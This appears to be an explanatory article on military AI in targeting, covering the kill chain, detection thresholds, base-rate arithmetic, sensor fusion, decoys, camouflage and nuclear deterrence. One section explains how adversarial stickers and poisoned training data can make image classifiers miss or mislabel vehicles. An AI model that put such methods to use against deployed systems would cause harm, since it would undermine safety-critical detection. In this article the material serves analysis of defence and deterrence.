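# Military AI in detection and strike: finding and hiding, attack and defence, human and machine decisions

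## How a target is found and struck, and where AI enters

Military AI is software that armed forces use to interpret sensor data, plan operations and guide weapons. Most of it learns its task from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Much of its current use is in targeting, which means choosing what to attack and how. Drones have added to this work because they film the front line in Ukraine around the clock, and staffs do not have enough people to watch the footage. Military AI is also relevant to older questions of strategy, such as whether an army or a missile force can hide, whether attacking is easier than defending, and how long leaders have to think before they act.

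### The kill chain

American officers divide the attack on a target that turns up unexpectedly into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The sequence is called the "kill chain", a term that also appears in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. Benitez (2017), in *It's About Time*, gives the times of one American strike, on 7 April 2003. At about 2 p.m. someone reported Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood, at 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to attack, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater. About 48 of the 60 minutes had passed before the bomber turned. The strike did not kill Saddam Hussein, whom American soldiers captured that December.

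Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a truck parked beside a line of trees. In the past, an analyst had to notice the truck on a screen. Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage*, a study partly from Ukraine's defence ministry, warn that operators who monitor several video streams at once can miss relevant activity. A detector, which is software that searches each frame for certain kinds of object, can now draw a box round the truck and alert the analyst. In August 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Українські оборонні компанії тренуватимуть власний ШІ на платформі Avengers Labs*, the ministry claimed that its own detector processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. The ministry was describing its own product, and a detection rate means little without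 the number of false alarms.

Before a detected truck can become a target, someone has to establish what it is, whose it is and exactly where it stands. This is the fix step. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification: friend, foe or neutral; the type of vehicle; and, where possible, its intent. Analysts worked these out by comparing the picture with other intelligence and by sending another sensor to look. Software now does part of the work for the first two levels. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Hé lộ vũ khí uy lực nhất của Ukraine* describes Ukrainian command posts that use Delta, the country's battlefield-management system. Screens there show green boxes for Russian equipment, blue ones for Ukrainian forces and orange ones where friend and foe are hard to tell apart. When a box flashed red for a running Russian soldier, a duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates into the computer.

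If the truck drives off, somebody has to keep following it. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual for all the American services, a staff that loses the track will probably have to repeat the fix step and possibly the find step. A camera operator used to do this by keeping the truck in view. A tracker is software that links the boxes in successive frames and gives each vehicle one identity, so that ten sightings of one truck do not become ten trucks on the map. This is hard because, to save computing power, such systems process about five frames a second instead of thirty, and both truck and camera move between frames. On 119 videos that Kostiv and colleagues gathered from Telegram, X and YouTube, their standard tracker swapped vehicles' identities 471 times. It also performed poorly when a vehicle left the picture for more than a couple of seconds,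 and when two drones filmed the same vehicle from different angles. If a truck spends half a minute under trees, the software may well give it a new identity when it comes out.

The decision to attack falls in the target step. Staff check the truck against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate the harm to anyone nearby, choose a weapon for the effect they want and obtain approval. The U.S. Air Force notes that this can be the longest step because of its many requirements, and warns that shortening the decision adds risk because it leaves less time for coordination. Software can now rank candidate targets, estimate collateral damage and suggest a weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) mentions an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition. Some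 of the gain in speed comes from simpler software. Digi24's *Delta, cea mai puternică armă a Ucrainei* retells a New York Times account in which the same running soldier's coordinates appeared as a diamond on a digital map that every unit nearby could see, and three attack drones took off within minutes.

To engage, a pilot steers the drone into the truck over a radio link, which the opponent tries to jam. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, the American defence analyst Paul Scharre describes one response to jamming that he saw at a Ukrainian test range in 2024. The pilot locked onto a target and took his hands off the controls, and the drone flew the last stretch alone and hit. The software used no sophisticated machine learning and simply kept the drone centred on a patch of pixels.

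Last, somebody assesses the result, traditionally by watching the footage. In the Delta episode, the first of the three drones missed, and the duty officer sent the location and video of the attack to other drone crews so they could try again. Delta also keeps a history of targets. Digi24 reports that one officer clicked on a Russian howitzer and saw when Ukrainian forces had first detected it, how often they had attacked it and which units had done so. According to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Щодня у систему DELTA додається понад 6600 уражень за допомогою дронів* (2026), soldiers entered more than 200,000 drone hits in June 2026, over 6,600 a day. Watching one minute of video for each hit would take about 110 hours a day.

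### From pixels to a score

A digital image is a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for the strength of red, green and blue. An image classifier, usually a neural network, multiplies the numbers in each small patch by a set of weights, adds them up and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. Early layers respond to edges and corners, and later ones to combinations of these, such as a row of wheels under a flat edge. The last layer produces a number *z* for each kind of object. A common formula, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts *z* into a confidence score between 0 and 1, so a *z* of 3 gives 0.95 and a *z* of −2 gives 0.12. A detector does this for many regions of the picture and also gives the coordinates of a box around each object it finds.

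Developers set the weights through training. They run the network on images in which people have already marked the vehicles, compare its scores with those labels, and repeatedly adjust the weights slightly to shrink the error. Labelled battlefield footage is therefore valuable to arms companies, and the Ukrainian ministry has offered to let local ones train their models on 5 million labelled frames. A score of 0.95 can be taken to mean that 95 of 100 such boxes contain a truck only if somebody has checked this on footage of the same kind.

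Somebody must also choose the threshold, the score above which the software raises an alarm. Google's teaching text *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains this with spam. If one e-mail scores 0.99 and another 0.51, a threshold of 0.5 flags both and a threshold of 0.95 flags only the first. A higher threshold reduces both false alarms and correct detections. How bad this trade-off is depends on how rare the target is. In the following invented case, a drone films 10,000 objects, of which 20 are military vehicles.

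| Threshold | Vehicles found | Vehicles missed | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 2 | 2% | about 200 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 12 | 8 | 0.1% | about 10 | 55% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that the detector wrongly flags. Because harmless objects outnumber vehicles 499 to 1, even a 2% rate means that eleven of every twelve alarms are wrong.

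How many real targets a strict threshold rejects depends on how far their scores overlap with the scores of everything else. In *Needle in a Haystack* (2026), engineers tracked drones with the radio signals of a 5G base station. They set their thresholds so that only 5% of real drones' scores fell below them, and the number of false objects per frame dropped from 61.34 to 2.58. The overlap was far greater for one of the detectors in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), which searched camera footage for drones. At a threshold of 0.001, it produced about 16,500 false detections along with the correct ones. When the threshold was 0.1, almost none of the correct detections survived the tracking stage.

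An opponent can widen the overlap on purpose. Camouflage often lowers the score of correct detections, as *SeamCam* (2026) notes, so a threshold that worked on trucks in the open will miss more trucks under nets, and lowering the threshold brings the false alarms back. Rain, fog and snow also reduce contrast and weaken detectors, according to *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026). Detectors make errors even when nobody is trying to hide. *UAV-Based Intelligent Traffic Surveillance System* (2025) reports that a civilian drone filming city traffic from 200 metres had a miss rate of 7.5%, and that 3.5% of its detections were wrong, with shadows or road markings mistaken for vehicles. The 3.5% is a share of detections, not a false-alarm rate in the sense above.

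### Analysis, decision support and autonomous weapons

AI has different uses in targeting, though public debate often treats them all as "killer robots". Software that draws a box round the truck, labels it and follows it performs automated analysis, which describes the picture. An AI decision-support system proposes a target or an action for a person to approve, for example by placing the truck at the top of a list with a suggested weapon. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also count filtering and flagging as decision support. The boundary between the two is not sharp, since an analyst will rarely attack what the software never flagged. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to drone video and other intelligence, includes both analysis and decision support.

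The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The definition does not require AI, and some people think it includes landmines. It does not cover the drone that Scharre watched, which was steering itself, because the pilot had picked the target. If the drone's software had been free to pick another truck after losing the first, it would have been an autonomous weapon.

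The difference between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system matters most when the classifier is wrong. If it gives a farmer's truck a score of 0.93, Blanchard and Bruun point out, an autonomous weapon relying on that score will attack unless something prevents it. A decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. This safeguard depends on the person's readiness to disagree, which is weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. An autonomous weapon should also have a higher score threshold, because each false alarm may lead to an attack, whereas an analyst can discard ten false alarms to find one real target.

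The same machine can belong in both categories. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator. A description of a system therefore needs to specify its configuration, including whether a person must approve each attack (a human in the loop), can only stop it (on the loop) or can do neither (out of the loop).

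### Deterrence

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack. Deterrence by denial works by making the opponent expect an attack to fail. For example, an army will not cross a river if it expects to lose its vehicles on the bank. Under deterrence by punishment, the attack might succeed, but the defender would then destroy something the attacker values more than what it gained. Nuclear deterrence works mainly by punishment, which makes it vulnerable because the defender's weapons must survive long enough to be used in retaliation.

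Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A counterforce strike aims to remove that ability by destroying the opponent's nuclear weapons before they can be used. States protect their weapons by putting them in hardened silos, in submarines, or on mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry and fire a missile and survive by moving and hiding. If a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker can find and destroy 90% of them, five remain. Whether five missiles are enough to deter depends on what the attacker is willing to lose. If a modest gain in detection raises the share destroyed to 98%, one launcher remains, and the possible retaliation falls by four-fifths.

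Better detection can strengthen deterrence in some cases and weaken it in others. Digi24 reports that drones and Delta have created a zone tens of kilometres wide along the Ukrainian front in which almost anything that moves can be attacked, and that Russian advances have nearly stopped. This is deterrence by denial, and it depends on finding targets quickly. Using the same ability to find another state's missile launchers weakens that state's deterrence by punishment.

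### Three balances

AI may therefore shift three balances. The first is between detection and concealment. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, includes hiding versus finding among four contests that AI could change, but calls its assessment preliminary. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre expects hiding to become harder, and camouflage, deception and decoys to become more valuable as a result. The second is the offence-defence balance, which is how hard or costly a successful attack is compared with a successful defence. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026) argues that military AI could alter this balance and add to instability unless states manage the change carefully. The third is between human and machine decisions, and concerns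 how much of the kill chain runs before a person judges the result, or without a person judging it at all.

Finding and hiding, attack and defence, and human and machine decisions are connected. RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* likewise links AI's effects on attack and defence, escalation and nuclear deterrence. A force is easier to strike when the opponent can find it. If its commanders fear a strike, they have less time to decide and a reason to fire early or to hand part of the decision to faster software. Both reactions undermine crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. But one step does not always lead to the next. A launcher may move after the opponent photographs it and before the missile arrives, and a government confident that enough of its weapons would survive a strike can wait to check whether an alarm is real.

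## Detection against concealment

In war, each side searches for the other's vehicles, guns and headquarters while trying to hide its own. Military writers call this the hider-finder competition. Neither side has to win it outright. The finder does well if it locates enough real targets before they move and wastes few weapons on harmless objects, and the hider does well if enough of its forces survive to do their job.

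The first steps of the kill chain are to detect, identify and track a target, and a hider usually needs to defeat only one of them. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with small drones brought close to them in lorries. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Anybody on the road could see the lorries, but the Russian authorities did not identify them as a threat. A net over a gun works by preventing detection, and driving away defeats tracking. Ten minutes after the last sighting, a truck that travels at 30 kilometres an hour may be anywhere within about 79 square kilometres. After an hour the area is about 2,800 square kilometres, although roads and rivers reduce it.

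### What AI adds to the search

An analyst who spent five seconds on each of 1,000,000 tiles of satellite imagery would need about 1,390 hours, or 58 days without a break, and by then most of the images would be out of date. If a detector scored every tile and passed on only the thousand or so most suspicious, the analyst would finish in about an hour and a half. Layton (2021), in *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a study for the Australian Defence College, argues that AI finds objects in cluttered surroundings faster and better than people do. He adds that opponents can fool it in various ways, and so expects armies to use it mainly to "find and fool". At the time, he considered AI unproven in combat.

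AI can also combine reports from different sensors into one estimate, a process called fusion. A camera records shape and colour but needs light and clear air. Synthetic-aperture radar builds an image from radio echoes collected along the path of a satellite or aircraft, and works at night and through cloud. Microphones pick up engines and gunfire. Radio receivers measure the direction of a transmission, and the transmitter is where two such bearings cross. Each gives weak evidence alone. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, expect future armies to collect everything from satellite radar to selfies on social media. They expect most of it to be irrelevant, noisy or false, and think that only machine learning can pick out the few useful signs in time. Burdette and his co-authors at RAND also expect AI to improve detection mainly by speeding up fusion as sensors multiply.

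Another method is change detection, in which software lines up two pictures of the same place, taken at different times, and marks the differences. Most of the ground does not change from one day to the next, so an analyst or a detector can look only at changes such as new tyre tracks, a missing tree or a new shed.

### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose that 50 of the million tiles each hold a mobile launcher, and that a detector catches 99% of launchers with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. These rates are generous. The civilian traffic drone mentioned earlier missed 7.5% of the vehicles below it, even though none of them was hiding.

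The detector flags 50 × 0.99 = 49.5 launchers and 999,950 × 0.001, or about 1,000, harmless tiles. Only 4.7% of the roughly 1,050 alerts are therefore real. People tend to expect a figure near 99% because they confuse the chance that a launcher triggers an alert with the chance that an alert means a launcher. The two differ this much because harmless tiles outnumber launchers by almost 20,000 to 1. The share of real targets among everything examined is called the base rate, and here it is 0.005%.

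A second sensor, such as a radar, then examines the flagged tiles. It has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's. It confirms 49.5 × 0.99, or about 49, of the launchers and wrongly confirms 1,000 × 0.001, or one, of the harmless tiles. About 98% of the remaining alerts are real.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability from new evidence, gives the same result and is easier to extend to several alerts. Before any alert, the odds that a tile holds a launcher are 1 to 19,999. An alert multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two rates, 0.99/0.001 = 990. The odds are roughly 1 to 20 after one alert, 49 to 1 after two independent alerts, and about 48,500 to 1 after three. Because each further independent sensor multiplies the odds, two or three mediocre sensors can provide stronger evidence than one excellent one.

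Change detection improves the odds by removing most of the empty tiles before the detector runs. If only 10,000 tiles have changed since yesterday and all 50 launchers are among them, the same single detector produces about ten false alarms instead of a thousand, and 83% of its alerts are real. But this works only for launchers that arrived or left between the two pictures. The hiding side can keep its launchers still, or drive tractors around and move nets at random so that many more tiles change.

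Checking each of the 1,050 alerts for two minutes takes 35 hours of work, which six analysts can finish within a working day. An army that fired a missile at every alert would hit about 1,000 places with no launcher, some of which would have people in them.

### How decoys defeat a second sensor

The jump from 4.7% to 98% depends entirely on the sensors' errors being independent, meaning that the radar errs no more often on the harmless tiles that fooled the camera than on other harmless tiles. This is seldom quite true, even when nobody is trying to deceive the sensors. A fuel tanker resembles a launcher to a camera because it is long and has many wheels, and to a radar because it is long and made of metal. If a tenth of the camera's false alarms also fool the radar, 100 remain instead of one, and two-thirds of the alerts are wrong.

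A hider can create such shared errors on purpose. A plywood launcher fools a camera but few other sensors. Metal foil adds a radar echo, a small stove imitates a warm engine, and a cheap transmitter imitates radio traffic. The following hypothetical cases use the same million tiles and 50 launchers.

| Case | Real launchers flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
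| Camera alone | about 50 | about 1,000 | 4.7% |
| Camera and radar, independent errors | 49 | 1 | 98% |
| Camera and radar, a tenth of the camera's false alarms also fool the radar | 49 | 100 | 33% |
| Camera and radar, 200 decoys that look real to both | 49 | 197 | 20% |
| Camera and radar, camouflage cuts each sensor's detection rate to 60% | 18 | 1 | 95% |

When 50 real launchers are hidden among 200 good decoys, the share of alerts that are real falls to about one in five. To raise it, the finder has to measure something the decoys lack, such as the deep ruts that real launchers leave or the lorries that bring their crews food and fuel. Better software will not raise it, nor will a third sensor that the decoys also fool. The hider can imitate the ruts and lorries too, but this makes decoys more expensive, and at some point another real launcher is the better purchase.

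Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that China's People's Liberation Army teaches "counter-AI warfare". Troops learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to notice when their own machines are wrong. Their article for Defense One (2025) describes an exercise in which the commander of the Red side scattered decoy guns over the range, along with what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. The Blue side, using AI-assisted targeting, fired at them and so revealed the positions of its own guns. This was an exercise, and the explanation comes from the commander whose trick had worked. Still, the result matters because a false alarm can expose the side that fires, as well as waste its ammunition.

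### Camouflage, radio silence and jamming

Camouflage increases the other error, missed targets. In the last case of the table, nets and paint reduce each sensor's detection rate to 60%. If the finder still requires both sensors to agree, it finds 18 of the 50 launchers with hardly any false alerts. If it accepts an alert from either sensor, it finds 42 launchers but gets 2,000 false alerts. Fusion therefore leaves the finder with the same trade-off between missed targets and false alerts as choosing a threshold does. A net that matches the leaves may not hide heat or radar echoes, so the hider needs materials that work against several sensors and has to keep using them whenever a sensor might be overhead.

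A unit that keeps radio silence gives the enemy no transmissions to locate. It can still receive orders, but it cannot use its radio to report, ask for help or steer a drone. Both armies in Ukraine have partly solved this problem for drones, which now often trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. The fibre carries the picture and the commands, so there is no radio signal to locate or jam.

Jamming means transmitting noise on the frequency that a receiver uses, strongly enough to drown the real signal. It can blind a radar or cut the link between a drone and its pilot. But a jammer is a powerful transmitter and therefore easy to locate, so it reveals that there is something worth hiding in the area it conceals. Singer and Graham describe Chinese troops learning to use a related method against software, swamping an opponent's battlefield computers with noise.

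### Adversarial patterns and poisoned data

An adversarial pattern is a design calculated to make a classifier fail. To cut a classifier's confidence that an image shows a truck from 0.95 to 0.12, the pattern has to lower *z*, the number from which the confidence is computed, by about 5. A much simplified classifier might calculate *z* by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. If the attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.05 and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, *z* falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5. A person would hardly notice the difference. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move *z* by only 0.05. The attacker needs to know the weights, or to design the pattern on a similar network and hope that it also works on the target.

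Such patterns can work on real objects. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their classifier misclassified it as a different traffic sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving car. However, the researchers knew the classifier they were attacking, and a stop sign is flat, faces the road and comes close to the camera. A gun crew under a drone doesn't know the software, or the angle and height from which the camera will film them.

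*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, RAND, 2022) examines attacks that hide objects from American military systems. It finds many of them impractical because the attacker has to know too much and has no realistic way to apply the concealing pattern. Older, simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective. Fusing data from different types of sensor and image resolutions reduces the risk further. This is plausible for paint, which does not affect radar. It is less reassuring for decoys, which can be designed to fool several sensors at once, and the study did not cover attacks that create false objects.

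Simple tricks defeated a detector in a test that Scharre describes in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers trained the detector for several days on U.S. Marines walking about, and then eight Marines tried to reach the robot that carried it without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box as they approached, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The Marines could evade the detector without knowing the model's weights, because it was enough to do something that was missing from the training pictures. This was a small test of one system, though, and training it on pictures of Marines under boxes would probably have fixed that particular weakness.

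Poisoned data causes damage earlier, while the network is still learning. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of launchers with a white stripe, labelled "tractor", to the training set. The network may learn that the stripe means a tractor, and the flaw will not show up in ordinary tests because their pictures have no stripe. Singer and Graham list poisoned data among the methods that Chinese troops practise. An attacker needs access to the opponent's data or a way to make the opponent collect misleading data. Public footage offers one such way, since researchers gather battlefield videos from Telegram and YouTube, where anybody can post. An army that labels its own pictures is safe from false labels, but perhaps not from decoys, which the hider could park under the army's drones for months so that the network learns the wrong shape.

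### The claim that nothing can hide

Predictions of a transparent battlefield, where the side that is searching can see everything that matters, are older than today's AI. Geist and Blumenthal quote Admiral Bill Owens, who thought at the turn of the century that American commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". In the 1990s another military leader promised that within the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything that moves on the surface of the earth. That period has ended, and nobody can do this. Believers in transparency can answer that sensors were always going to arrive before the means to interpret their data, and that AI now supplies those means.

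The best argument for detection over concealment is repetition, because a hider has to evade every sensor pass and the finder has to succeed only once. If each pass has a 5% chance of detecting a vehicle, the chance of at least one detection in 50 passes is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. Cheap drones and many satellites can make 50 passes quickly. But this calculation assumes that the passes are independent. If the vehicle is in a tunnel, every pass fails for the same reason, and if it is under a good net, most of them do. Repetition is hardest on forces that have to keep moving or firing, because each move or shot is another chance to make a mistake.

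Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, disputes that new sensors and weapons have revolutionised war. In *Back in the Trenches* (2023) he argues that weapons have been growing deadlier for more than a century, and that armies have responded by spreading out, digging in and using the terrain. On this view, the same technology can do severe harm to an army that does these things badly and much less to one that does them well. He points out that some offensives in Ukraine broke through and others failed, although both armies had drones throughout. Biddle was writing before small drones became as numerous as they are now. His argument is weaker if they can search every tree line and cellar, though having more drones does not let them see through a cellar roof.

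In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection, that a drone looking for targets is also a target and has to hide from air defences and electronic warfare. They examined the wars in Syria, in western Libya and over Nagorno-Karabakh, and concluded that drones did well where the opponent lacked the equipment or skill to find them, and needed support from other forces to be effective. The argument fits the fairly large and expensive drones of those wars better than the small ones that followed. Losing several drones that cost a few hundred dollars each can be worthwhile for an army if they find one gun.

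### Why AI might favour the hider

Geist and Blumenthal go further than either and suggest that AI may help hiders more than finders. They point out that the hider knows the truth about its own forces and can model them in detail from its own records, whereas the finder has to learn from incomplete data that the hider may have falsified. In the past, armies made little systematic use of this advantage. British planners in the Second World War persuaded Germany to expect the Allied landing at Calais rather than in Normandy, but they worked informally rather than systematically. Commanders also disliked committing men and equipment to a ruse that might fail.

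Machine learning could make such improvised deception routine. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces fakes, a second tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves by competing with the other. The method can produce photographs of people who do not exist, and Geist and Blumenthal think it could also produce convincing radar or radio signatures of military equipment. A finder can train software to recognise fakes, but this requires real examples for comparison, and the hider can spoil those by mixing false features into its genuine radio traffic. Deception can also work without presenting a coherent false picture. An image that went viral in 2019 looks like a room at first glance but contains no recognisable object. If a hider could make a whole district similarly confusing with decoys, false signals and carefully placed real equipment, the finder would have plenty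 of data but be unable to interpret it. Geist and Blumenthal call software that plans such deception a "fog of war machine".

Geist and Blumenthal also doubt that sensor fusion can improve as much as the finder needs. If three sensors each report the positions of ten moving trucks, the finder has to work out which reports belong to the same truck. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1, or about 3.6 million, ways to match the reports of two sensors, and about 13 trillion ways to match all three. For two sensors, good methods find the best match without trying every combination. For three or more, the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is always fast as the numbers grow. Engineers therefore use approximations, and Geist and Blumenthal expect hiders to look for cases in which these fail.

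This argument shows less than it may seem to, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. If the ten trucks are 5 kilometres apart, a laptop finds the match at once. The problem becomes hard when many similar objects are close together, so the hider has to create that crowding with decoys, at its own expense. Approximate answers are also often good enough, since a gunner needs a position within a few metres, not a proof that it is the best possible one. The point about missing information is stronger, because no amount of computing can separate a real launcher from a decoy if both send the same data to every sensor.

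The hider also faces practical difficulties. It must know roughly how the opponent's sensors and software work to fool them, and it sees the results only when the opponent shoots at a decoy or fails to shoot at something real. Its own units also have to know which guns on the map are real. Geist and Blumenthal's essay uses historical examples to argue about what should happen, but it tests none of this.

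### RAND's 2026 assessment

In a RAND study of January 2026, Burdette and six colleagues treat each of four contests as a "building block" of warfare. They ask what AI could do for each side in a contest and which would gain on balance. They offer this framework as a starting point for a more systematic debate about military AI.

Burdette and his colleagues conclude that AI will make finding better, but that more sophisticated hiding "could help offset" the gain, so the competition between the two would continue. They say this depends on armed forces developing new approaches and investing in deception, which implies that an army that buys sensors but neglects decoys would be easier to find. They recommend that the United States fund experiments with AI tools that counter an opponent's AI-enabled sensing, and that it assume its opponents will adapt.

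ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes the researchers' idea of a fog of war machine, in which software would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, schedule troop movements for the gaps between satellite passes, and generate false radio traffic. It would sometimes let the opponent see real forces, if that added to the confusion. The planner would maximise confusion within a budget. According to ScienceBlog, the researchers argue that a clever hider with cheap decoys can keep a much better equipped finder guessing, and that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have.

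Edward Geist is one of the seven authors, so the study is not independent support for his earlier essay. In 2019 Geist and Blumenthal thought that AI seemed likely to increase the hider's advantages, while the 2026 study says that better hiding could help make up for better finding. The case for deception is still about what armies could do if they tried, and it has become more modest as the finder's tools have improved.

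### What Ukraine shows

The front in Ukraine, where drones watch a zone tens of kilometres deep, is the closest thing to a test of the prediction that battlefields will become transparent. The prediction has nearly come true there for vehicles in daylight and good weather. However, how far the zone extends depends on the drones' range and on how many an army can keep in the air. The zone exists because both sides fly enormous numbers of drones over one strip of land, and nobody watches a whole country this way.

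People and supplies still move inside the zone. In autumn 2025 Russian soldiers got into the city of Pokrovsk in groups of two or three, often in fog, which obscures a drone camera's view. Both armies also send supplies forward on small unmanned ground vehicles. If Ukrainian soldiers were still recording more than 6,600 drone hits a day in June 2026, there were still thousands of targets a day to hit after years of constant observation. Even if the Ukrainian defence ministry's detector finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, as the ministry claims, it misses the other 30%. None of these figures shows what share of all movement gets through, because movement that nobody detects isn't counted.

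Biddle's explanation fits much of this. Soldiers in Ukraine still survive by spreading out and using cover and weather, as they did in earlier wars, but hiding increasingly limits what an attacking army can do. An army that can move only in twos and threes has trouble gathering and supplying the hundreds of men and dozens of vehicles it needs to break through a defended line.

Both sides in the war in Ukraine use decoys widely. Russia sends cheap decoy drones along with its attack drones so that Ukrainian air defences waste ammunition and attention on them. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), which draws its lessons from Ukraine, concludes that deception keeps its value and that new technology is changing how armies plan and carry it out. It is harder to establish how often decoys work, because their owners publish film of missiles hitting plywood launchers but have nothing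 to film when the opponent recognises a decoy and ignores it. A crew that destroys a good decoy may well record a hit on a real gun, so some of the hits that Ukrainian soldiers record may be hits on decoys.

The evidence suggests that finders have the advantage over open ground, within drone range and against anything large, while hiders have it in bad weather, in buildings, underground and wherever small groups are enough for the task. The evidence does not yet support the larger claim made for AI-planned deception, because most of the successful hiding in Ukraine relied on fog, cellars, nets and ordinary lorries.

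### What uncertainty does to deterrence

A detection system good enough to stop tanks may be far from good enough to disarm a nuclear power, because a tenth of that power's mobile launchers, if they survived, could destroy several cities. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes a disagreement over whether AI could make a disarming strike possible. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang fear that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could create an opportunity for one. Geist expects AI to add to the fog of war, so that no attacker can rely on destroying every weapon and nuclear deterrence holds. Karadeniz's (2025) review of Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, traces his position to the limits of reasoning under uncertainty, which Geist believes make total awareness impossible.

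Even if Geist is right, the uncertainty has a drawback. He and Blumenthal warned in 2019 that states will feel less secure if they know they are being fooled but not how. Offers of openness would not help much, since each government would suspect that what the other showed it was staged. The attacker hesitates because some launchers it has found may be decoys, but the defender cannot be sure that its decoys work and may wonder in a crisis whether the opponent has seen through them.

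A state can also try to hide its forces by tampering with an opponent's detection software. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly studied what happens when military AI works, and have paid little attention to how an attack on it could affect credibility, trust and escalation. A government might discover during a crisis that someone has corrupted the detector it uses to watch the other side's forces. It might not be able to tell whether the other side did this only to protect its launchers or because it was about to use them.

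## Whether AI can locate submarines and mobile missiles

A disarming strike is an attack that leaves a nuclear power unable to retaliate effectively. The attacker has to eliminate nearly all of the defender's missiles, because a few surviving ones could destroy several cities.

Concrete protects missiles less well than it did. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), in which the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press summarise their own research, gives the chance that one American submarine-launched warhead destroys a hardened silo. It was about 9% in 1985 and had risen to about 90% by 2017. States that fear for their silos therefore depend more on weapons that an attacker cannot locate, which means mobile launchers and missile submarines. The argument that AI could expose these too has five premises:

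1. Sensors cover the areas where the launchers and submarines hide.
2. Software recognises them in the data.
3. The attacker keeps track of each one until a weapon arrives.
4. The weapons destroy nearly all of them at about the same time.
5. The defender does not adapt in the meantime.

### How much has to go right

Suppose the defender has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker finds and destroys each with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or 37%, and on average one survives. There is a 26% chance that two or more survive.

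| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none of 100 survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

A 99% chance of destroying each launcher is hard to achieve because it has to cover every step. If the attacker has a 99% chance of observing the right area, and the same chance of recognising the launcher, of keeping track of it and of hitting it, the combined chance is 96%. Four launchers then survive on average, and the chance that none does is below 2%. If the defender also has four submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each, the 37% in the table falls to 24%.

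These figures are valid only if failures are independent, but one bank of fog, one jammer or one unfamiliar kind of net could hide many launchers at once. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the attacker's system works well and each launcher has only a 0.1% chance of surviving, and a 10% chance that something goes wrong and each has a 9.1% chance. The average is still one survivor, but the chance of destroying all 100 launchers rises from 37% to 81%. The attacker also faces a 10% risk that about nine survive. In the extreme case, where either all 100 survive or none do, the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying them all and a 1% chance of destroying none.

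For a given average success rate, correlated failures make a perfect strike more likely and a failed one much worse. They also limit how confident the attacker can be. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the defender has a trick that defeats the whole system, the attacker cannot be more than 90% sure of success, however well the software did in trials. The defender can have shared weaknesses too. For example, a stolen patrol schedule might expose every launcher at once.

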